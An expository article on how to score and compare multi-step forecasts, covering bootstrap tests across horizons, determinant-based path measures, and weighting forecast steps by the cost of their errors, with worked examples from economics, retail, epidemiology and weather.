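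The steps in real forecasts are correlated, so Quaedvlieg finds the threshold with a block bootstrap. He arranges the loss differences in a table with one row per origin and one column per step, then draws blocks of consecutive rows at random to build a new table of the same length. Keeping the rows whole preserves the correlation between steps, and drawing consecutive rows preserves much of the correlation between origins. He subtracts the original averages so that the forecasters are equal on average in the resampled data, then calculates the test statistic. He repeats this 999 times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

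A significant result in the uniform test does not reliably show that one forecaster is better at every step. The bootstrap sets the test's threshold by assuming that the forecasters are equal at every step. If B instead equals A at one of 12 independent steps and is far better at the other 11, the test will wrongly find B uniformly superior whenever the statistic at the tied step exceeds −0.77, which happens 78% of the time. Correlation between steps reduces the problem, but in one of Quaedvlieg's simulations the test still found uniform superiority in up to 20% of samples for a forecaster that was truly worse at step 1 and better at the other 19. It is therefore safer to read a significant result as evidence that the two forecasters are not equal throughout the window.

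### When more steps make a test stronger

Quaedvlieg generated loss differences for windows of up to 20 steps. When the two forecasters were equally accurate, all the tests gave false positives in about 5% of samples, as intended. He then made one forecaster better at every step, with both its advantage and the noise growing along the window. The table shows the share of 10,000 samples, each with 500 forecast origins, in which each test detected a moderate advantage.

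| Test | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final step only | 19.7% | 48.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |
| Uniform | 19.5% | 42.2% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Average | 19.5% | 53.5% | 61.7% | 61.9% |

Testing only the final step worked best in a five-step window. In longer windows, the noise at the last step grew faster than the advantage. Testing the average over the whole window kept the evidence from the earlier steps, but extending the window from 10 to 20 steps added almost no evidence.

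More steps can also weaken a test. When the advantage stayed constant while the noise grew quickly, the uniform test detected a larger advantage 47% of the time with one step and 20% of the time with 20 steps. When the advantage grew and the noise did not, the detection rate for a smaller advantage rose from 10% to 63%.

These simulations are little help in deciding how many origins a study needs. Quaedvlieg made the true advantage smaller as the number of origins increased, so the detection rates are almost the same for 250, 500 and 1,000 origins. If the advantage were fixed, it would be easier to detect with more origins.

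### Direct and iterated forecasts of 170 series

Quaedvlieg also applied the tests to 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. An earlier study by Marcellino, Stock and Watson had compared direct and iterated forecasts of the same series only at horizons of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Quaedvlieg tested every horizon from 2 to 24 months, using four rules for choosing how many past months each model included.

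In tests at single steps, iterated forecasts were rarely significantly better early in the window. By month 24, they were significantly better for about 30% of the series under most of the rules and about 60% when the models used 12 past months. The result could also depend heavily on where the window ended. With models that used four past months, the share fell from almost half the series at step 19 to about 30% at step 20.

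Over all 23 steps, the average test favoured iterated forecasts for 50% to 70% of the series, and the uniform test favoured them for about 20%. The share rose almost steadily as Quaedvlieg added steps, so these results depended less on exactly where the window ended. Direct forecasts rarely won more often than chance would explain.

For the ratio of inventories to sales in retail trade, iterated forecasts were more accurate than direct forecasts at every step of the 24-month window except the last. Only four of the single-step differences were significant, but both tests that combine the steps favoured iterated forecasts. Scoring only the final step would have favoured direct forecasts.

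The tests can also give conflicting results. For yields on highly rated corporate bonds, direct forecasts were slightly more accurate at every step. The uniform test was significant for every window ending at step 3 or later, while the average test was significant only when the window ran to step 24. Across the 170 series, Quaedvlieg found only three cases in which the uniform test was significant and the average test was not.

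### Small samples and searches for the best step

Quaedvlieg's tests cover models fitted once or refitted on a moving window of fixed length, but not models refitted on all the data so far. Ballarin, Dellaportas and colleagues (2022) therefore left out that last case in *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data*, when they applied a version of the uniform test to forecasts of American economic growth up to eight quarters ahead. This version keeps every model that the test can't rule out as one of the best. They also warned that little is known about how well it detects differences in small samples.

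Their results support the warning. With models refitted on a moving window and tested on 2008 to 2019, the 90% confidence set still included all nine models. One of these, a regression on monthly and daily data, had a larger error at all eight steps than a simple model based on the previous quarter's growth, and about twice the error at the eighth. The test period contained only 48 quarters, and many of the forecast windows overlapped.

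A researcher can still test whether a forecaster is better at some steps or in some periods, as long as the threshold accounts for the search. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) forecast British inflation 1 to 24 months ahead from individual shop prices in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*. They compare the largest test statistic across all the steps and many time intervals with the largest values that arise by chance in bootstrap samples. Searching over time intervals mattered because the forecasts from shop prices beat a standard model based on past inflation only after 2020.

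### Eight forecasts of the same year

Even with decades of data, the result can depend on how the test handles correlation between years. Krüger and Plett studied fixed-event forecasts, repeated forecasts of the same outcome as its date approaches. They compared two sets of 80% prediction intervals for American economic growth and inflation, one based on past forecast errors and the other on a survey of professional forecasters. They used a score that favors narrow intervals but adds a penalty when the outcome falls outside them.

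They first ran a separate test at each of eight distances, from about 6 to 98 weeks before the end of the target year, using 36 to 42 years of data for each test. After a Bonferroni correction, the intervals based on past errors were significantly better at the three shortest distances for growth and at four of the five shortest for inflation.

They then averaged the score difference over all eight distances, following Quaedvlieg's approach. Only 33 years had complete data, so they had 33 observations, even though each one combined several forecasts. They ran four versions of the Diebold–Mariano test, which differ in how they treat correlation between years.

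| Treatment of correlation between years | p-value, growth | p-value, inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Range of correlation chosen from the data | 0.050 | below 0.001 |
| Range fixed in advance, with a small-sample correction | 0.047 | below 0.001 |
| Cosine-based estimate with a stricter threshold | 0.192 | below 0.001 |
| Correlation ignored | 0.055 | 0.001 |

The advantage for inflation is clear in every version of the test. For growth, the same 33 averages can give a p-value of about 5% or 19%, depending on the version. Krüger and Plett say it is not obvious which version of their single-distance tests is most suitable, and the same doubt applies to tests on the averages.

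### Levels and changes can have different winners

Before testing whether two methods differ in accuracy, a researcher has to choose which quantity to score. Clements and Hendry (1993) point out in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors* that one method can have the lower mean squared error for levels and another for changes from one period to the next, even though levels and changes describe the same path when the starting value is known.

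Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each predict two steps ahead from many origins, with errors that average zero. A's squared error averages 10 at each step, and the product of its two errors averages 9, so its errors are highly correlated. B's squared error averages 8 at each step, and its errors are uncorrelated. If e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> are a forecaster's errors at the two steps, its error in predicting the change from the origin to step 1 is e<sub>1</sub>, and its error in predicting the change from step 1 to step 2 is e<sub>2</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>.

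| Forecaster | Mean squared error, levels | Mean squared error, changes | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 19 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 64 |

B is better for levels and A for changes, although neither has altered its forecasts. Clements and Hendry propose a measure that ranks them the same way in both cases. Let **e**<sub>k</sub> be the column of H signed errors from origin k. The measure is the determinant of the matrix of their average squares and products:

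$$\Phi=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf e_k\mathbf e_k^{\top}\qquad\qquad \text{measure}=\det\Phi$$

For A, this is 10 × 10 − 9 × 9 = 19. Switching to changes multiplies the errors by a matrix M whose determinant is 1. The measure is then det(MΦM<sup>⊤</sup>) = (det M)² det Φ = det Φ, the same as before.

The determinant also equals the squared error at step 1 multiplied, for each later step, by the part of that step's squared error that can't be predicted from the earlier errors. For A, this gives 10 × 1.9, because its error at step 2 mostly repeats its error at step 1. For B, it gives 8 × 8. A therefore scores better, although B is better for a user who needs only the value at step 2. A forecaster who always made the same error at both steps would have a determinant of zero, the best possible score, however large the errors were.

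The measure also needs many origins. With fewer origins than steps, the determinant is zero for every forecaster, so a single origin can't rank them. The matrix has 78 different entries to estimate with 12 steps, and 66,795 with 365 daily steps. A published reply, *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, objects that Clements and Hendry neglect other criteria for choosing a measure, and that the link between their simulation and real data is unclear.

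### Tests of whole paths

*Path forecast evaluation* (Jordà and Marcellino, 2010) addresses the uncertainty of a single forecaster's path. When each step has its own 90% interval, the chance that every true value falls inside its interval can be far below 90%. Jordà and Marcellino construct regions intended to contain the whole path with a stated probability, allowing for correlation between steps. They also test whether a set of forecasts is internally consistent, but this does not show which of two forecasters is better.

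*Testing for Differences in Path Forecast Accuracy* (Martinez, 2019) uses the determinant to test whether two forecasters differ in accuracy. The general version of the test estimates the variability of the difference from the data, while another version assumes that the errors are normally distributed. In simulations with 24 steps and only 32 origins, the general version gave false positives in 0.25% of samples and a test of average loss did so in 0.02%, far below the intended 5%. Tests that reject this rarely will also miss many real differences. The version that assumes normal errors came close to 5%, but the simulated errors were normal.

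The determinant tests were better than the average-loss test at detecting differences in how much errors varied and how they carried over from step to step. They were worse at detecting bias, which tends to persist along the window and so makes later errors predictable from earlier ones. This is a drawback for judging trends, since a forecaster who misses the same trend from every origin has this kind of bias.

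The determinant can rank forecasts very differently from their accuracy at each step. Martinez compared the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts with six alternatives for 1985 to 2000. One economic model had the worst growth forecasts at every step, but by the determinant test its path was significantly more accurate than the staff's because of how its errors were related across steps.

Martinez also tested forecasts of Hurricane Irma's position in 2017, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. With equal weights on the seven steps, the European weather model had the worst score of six methods, and the official American forecast was significantly better (p = 0.006). With all the weight on the last step, the European model beat the official forecast. Martinez's measure counts only the part of the last error that earlier errors don't predict, so this is not quite a final-step score.

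The p-value for Irma comes from 37 forecasts of one storm. The forecasters issued updates every six hours, so 37 consecutive origins would span nine days and give at most two five-day windows that don't overlap.

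## Which steps should count for which use?

The ranking of the Hurricane Irma forecasts changed with the weights given to the steps. Data from more storms could make each ranking more certain, but the choice of weights would still depend on what someone will do with the forecast.

### When one future value decides

Buczyński and colleagues designed their price forecasts for a business that rents out phones and laptops by subscription. The company sets its fees in advance and recovers the rest of each device's cost by selling it afterwards. It loses money if it overestimates the resale price, and if it underestimates the price, it charges customers too much, which makes the service less attractive.

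Suppose the company buys a phone for 3,000 złoty, expects to sell it for 2,300 after a year, and sets fees to cover the 700 difference. If the phone sells for 2,000, the company is 300 złoty short, however accurate the forecasts for the earlier months were. Including those months, which are easier to forecast, would lower the average error and obscure the only error that cost the company money.

Position forecasts can have a single target too. *SPOT!* (Noh, Park and Hwang, 2025) predicts which traffic camera a car will appear on next after it leaves another camera's view. An operator given the right camera can keep tracking the car even if the predicted route through the blind spot was wrong. The route still matters for making the forecast, because the system finds candidate cameras by following possible routes from one intersection to the next.

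A final-step score suits these users only if the final step, H, is the one they need. A company that takes several weeks to sell a returned phone should average the errors over those weeks, which makes the score less dependent on one date. The company should also report the average signed error, since overestimates and underestimates have different consequences.

### When every step matters

A shop that restocks weekly makes a new decision at each step, and an accurate forecast for week 5 doesn't make up for empty shelves in week 2. The window average suits this shop if each unit of error costs about the same in every week.

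The intermediate steps can also matter as much as the final one. Wu and colleagues estimate the time to a collision by comparing the predicted paths of two vehicles and checking the distances between them, along and across the road, against safety limits. Suppose a car moves into the next lane after one second instead of the predicted two and a half. The forecast for the third second may be exactly right, but a driver relying on it would have had no warning of the car cutting in.

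The last step also matters beyond the prediction window, because Wu and colleagues extend each path by holding that step's predicted acceleration and rate of turn constant. An error in either value therefore affects every later position, and neither ADE nor FDE includes those positions.

### Errors that cancel in a total

Some users need only the total, not the final value or the separate steps. A hospital that orders a week's supply of test kits can use Monday's surplus on Tuesday, so errors of opposite sign offset each other. In the next example, the true value is 100 every day for a week.

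| Daily forecasts | Average of daily APEs | Final day | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 90, 110, 90, 110, 90, 100 | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 97 every day | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 112, 108, 104, 100, 96, 92, 88 | 6.9% | 12% | 0% |

The second forecast has the lowest daily error but is the only one that gets the total wrong. The third predicts a steady fall that never happens, but its total is exactly right because its overestimates early in the week cancel its underestimates later. A good score on the total therefore doesn't show that a forecast has the trend right.

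Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, report both kinds of error for seven-day forecasts of COVID-19 cases in Cyprus. The daily MAPE is the window average of the APEs. With K forecast origins, true values y and signed errors e, the score for the total is

$$\text{MAPE of the total}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\left|\sum_{h=1}^{7} e_{k,h}\right|}{\sum_{h=1}^{7} y_{k,h}}$$

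The methods were tested on three periods between 2020 and 2022. The table covers the second, which contained no pandemic wave, and the third, which comes at the end of the data. XGBoost forecasts by adding together the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Method | Second period, daily | Second period, total | Third period, daily | Third period, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 32.0% | 20.1% | 39.3% | 25.1% |
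| Last week's average | 22.1% | 18.3% | 24.5% | 18.0% |
| Same day last week | 29.0% | 18.3% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| ARIMA | 27.6% | 15.8% | 30.9% | 17.7% |
| XGBoost, Cyprus only | 25.3% | 15.2% | 25.1% | 15.7% |
| XGBoost, all countries | 19.2% | 11.9% | 20.3% | 13.8% |

A forecast that repeats last week's daily average and one that repeats last week day by day give the same weekly total, so they have the same error on the total. Their daily errors differ because the second forecast also copies last week's random ups and downs.

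In the second and third test periods, ARIMA had a higher daily error than last week's average but a lower error for the total. The same was true of XGBoost trained only on Cypriot data. In the first period, ARIMA was better than last week's average on both scores. XGBoost trained on all the countries was better than every simple method on both scores in all three periods. Scoring the total instead of the daily values therefore changed the ranking of some methods, but not the main finding that data from other countries helped.

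ARIMA led by only 0.3 percentage points in the third period, but measured in cases, its error for the weekly total was 12% lower than that of last week's average. Errors in cases also give a clearer measure of how much the daily errors cancelled. The two percentage scores have different denominators, so a day with few cases has a large influence on the daily MAPE and little on the total. Last week's average was off by 155 cases a day, which would add up to 1,085 a week if every error within a week had the same sign. Its weekly total was off by 910, so 16% of the error cancelled. ARIMA was off by 171 cases a day, which would add up to 1,197 in the same way, but its total was off by 805, so 33% cancelled.

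The daily scores deserve some caution. Where the authorities had not reported cases every day, Komodromos and colleagues spread the reported total evenly over the missing days. This favors flat daily forecasts, such as last week's average, but has less effect on the total.

### Reporting the error at each step

A researcher publishing for many readers can't know which steps each one needs. A list of errors by step lets readers calculate the final-step score, the window average or any other weighted average. They can't calculate the error in the total from this list, because that requires the signed errors from each origin, so a study has to report the error in the total separately.

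For example, the subscription business may have contracts of different lengths. In the year-long forecasts, ETS had errors of 15.1% on day 180 and 30.3% on day 365, while NHITS had errors of 15.8% and 29.7%. If some contracts end on day 180 and the rest on day 365, ETS has the lower average error when fewer than about 54% run for the full year, and NHITS does when more do. N-BEATS had lower errors than both on both days, so the company would prefer it for any mix of the two contract lengths.

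A much larger comparison shows how a score averaged over steps can mislead someone who needs only the next value. In *Multi-output Ensembles for Multi-step Forecasting*, Cerqueira and Torgo (2023) combined the forecasts of 30 models for 3,568 series, up to 18 steps ahead. They compared a simple average of the models' forecasts with eight methods that weight the models unequally or select one, mostly according to past accuracy.

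At step 1, five of the eight methods had a lower error than the simple average on the median series. Only two did at step 18, and only two did over the whole window. A reader who saw only the window average would therefore reject three methods that were better than the simple average at step 1. The method that weights models by their errors over the last 50 observations rose from fourth at step 1 to first at step 18.

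The differences were often small. The strongest method at step 1 trains extra models to predict each model's error. Over the whole window, it beat the simple average by more than 1% on about 40% of the series, lost by more than 1% on about 25%, and was within 1% on the rest. Cerqueira and Torgo removed trends by differencing every series before training, so the study is not good evidence about which method forecasts a trend best.

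In a 2025 version of the study, Cerqueira and Torgo report the same counts of five and two, but they used the same series, so this is not independent confirmation. They recommend their two best weighting methods for short horizons and suggest considering equal weights for long ones. They also warn that the results may depend on their choice of models, which included neither ARIMA nor neural networks.

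### Training and choosing a model

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, which for multi-step neural networks is usually the average squared error over the whole window. Developers then use a score to choose the settings and the final model. If the loss or the score emphasizes steps the user doesn't need, the model may predict the steps they do need poorly.

Ma, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *To See Far, Look Close*, argue that long training windows cause this problem. They trained eight kinds of model to forecast 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps and tested each over all four lengths. They cut off the end of the forecast if the test was shorter than the training length, and fed the model's forecasts back in as input to predict the next block if it was longer. The table gives the mean squared error for three of the models on hourly data from an electricity transformer and on weather data.

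| Data and model | First 96 steps, trained on 96 | First 96 steps, trained on 720 | All 720 steps, trained on 96 | All 720 steps, trained on 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, PatchTST | 0.405 | 0.479 | 0.455 | 0.521 |
| Electricity, iTransformer | 0.392 | 0.473 | 0.476 | 0.553 |
| Electricity, DLinear | 0.404 | 0.411 | 0.481 | 0.488 |
| Weather, PatchTST | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
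| Weather, iTransformer | 0.174 | 0.177 | 0.382 | 0.352 |
| Weather, DLinear | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.317 | 0.316 |

When scored on the first 96 steps, all three models did better if they were trained on 96 steps, although the difference was often tiny. When scored on all 720 steps, training on 96 steps gave better results on the electricity data but worse results on the weather data.

Training on exactly the tested length seems to have no special advantage, though Ma and colleagues' results don't suggest that it does harm. It gave the best result in 23% of cases on the electricity data and 30% on the weather data. Ma and colleagues stress how low these figures are, but they compared four training lengths, so a length picked at random would be best about 25% of the time.

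To explain the results, Ma and colleagues examined the gradients, which give the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. They split the 720-step window into four segments and compared each segment's gradient with the others and with the gradient for the whole window. Cosine similarity is 1 for two gradients in the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between segments was mostly near zero and sometimes negative. The similarity to the whole-window gradient rose with each segment's distance from the forecast origin. They call this "Distal Dominance" and conclude that distant steps control training, so the model never learns the near ones properly.

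However, the four segments are 96, 96, 144 and 384 steps long, so the last contains 53% of the window. Suppose the average gradients of the segments were equally large and completely unrelated. A segment of n<sub>s</sub> steps would then have a similarity to the whole-window gradient of

$$\frac{n_s}{\sqrt{96^2+96^2+144^2+384^2}}=\frac{n_s}{432}$$

This gives 0.22, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.89, so most of the reported pattern could come from the lengths alone. The first two segments have the same length, so the rise between them needs another explanation. Later errors may be larger, which would produce larger gradients because the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error.

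DLinear has separate parameters for each step, so gradients from distant steps can't interfere with near ones. It loses little accuracy when trained on long prediction windows, which fits the explanation by Ma and colleagues. But on the electricity data, its error over the first 96 steps varied between 0.369 and 0.411 across the four training window lengths. Something other than interference must have caused that variation, perhaps the point at which training stopped, and it may also account for part of the gap in the other models.

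Whatever the cause, a user who needs only the first 96 steps has little reason to train on all 720 with equal weights. For a user who needs the whole window, the large influence of the last 384 steps is an expected result of weighting every step equally.

The choice of steps doesn't always matter much. Cerqueira and Torgo also tried four ways of weighting the models in their combinations, using past errors at the first step, at the last step, at each step separately, or averaged over the window. The four gave similar results, though the two best combination methods did slightly better with weights based on first-step errors.

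Errors at the end of one window can also help correct the next forecast. *EPOC* (Fujimoto and Nishi, 2026) uses a trained model's recent errors to adjust its forecasts without changing the model. After each 24-step window, the method keeps four numbers that summarize how the errors varied over the window, plus the last error. Fujimoto and Nishi tested it on eight data sets with two models, in 96 combinations of data, model and training run.

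The correction reduced the mean squared error by an average of 15.4%, or 13.4% without the last error as a separate input. Using the last error gave a squared error between 1.65% and 2.20% lower than using the first, middle or average error of the window instead. When Fujimoto and Nishi estimated the last error from the four-number summary instead of storing it, the reduction was still 15.0%, so most of the benefit did not require the exact value.

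These results don't support scoring forecasts on the last step. The windows follow each other without a gap, so the last error of one window is the most recent error when the next forecast begins. That error is useful because when one forecast ends too low, the next is likely to start too low. Fujimoto and Nishi measured accuracy over all 24 steps and did not report which steps improved most.

### Weighting steps by what their errors cost

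A user who knows roughly what errors cost can calculate a score that fits the decision. Let c<sub>h</sub> be the cost of one unit of error at step h. The total cost C and the cost-weighted average error are

$$C=\sum_{h=1}^{H}c_h\,|e_h|\qquad\qquad \text{cost-weighted average}=\frac{C}{\sum_{h=1}^{H}c_h}$$

The window average and the final-step score are again special cases.

Suppose the shop from the five-week example has a supplier that needs two weeks to deliver. Stock for weeks 1 and 2 is already on its way, so the forecasts for those weeks can't change anything. Today's order is for week 3, and the manager estimates that each unit of error in that week's forecast costs €6. The shop can still revise its orders for weeks 4 and 5, so errors in those weeks only disrupt its plans for staff and storage, which costs €2 per unit in week 4 and €1 in week 5. The manager compares the original forecast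 with a second one.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sales | 100 | 120 | 125 | 140 | 150 |
| Original forecast | 102 | 114 | 120 | 133 | 138 |
| Second forecast | 110 | 131 | 126 | 148 | 164 |
| Cost per unit of error | €0 | €0 | €6 | €2 | €1 |

The original forecast costs 6 × 5 + 2 × 7 + 1 × 12 = €56, and the second costs 6 × 1 + 2 × 8 + 1 × 14 = €36.

| Score | Original forecast | Second forecast |
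|---|---|---|
| Window average, in units | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Final step, in units | 12 | 14 |
| Cost-weighted average, in units | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Total cost | €56 | €36 |

The second forecast is worse on both the window average and the final step, but it costs the shop €20 less because it is almost exactly right for week 3.

Costs can also depend on whether the forecast is too low or too high. In week 3, the original forecast was too low and the second was too high. If running short costs €6 per unit but an unsold unit costs only €2 to store, the second forecast's cost falls to €32. If the goods spoil and an unsold unit costs €10, that cost rises to €40, still less than €56.

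The manager should set the costs before looking at the errors, because afterwards the manager could easily find weights that favour a preferred forecaster. As with any score, the manager should average the cost over many origins. The manager's estimates don't have to be precise. If the costs for weeks 4 and 5 stay the same, the second forecast is cheaper whenever a unit of error in week 3 costs more than €1.
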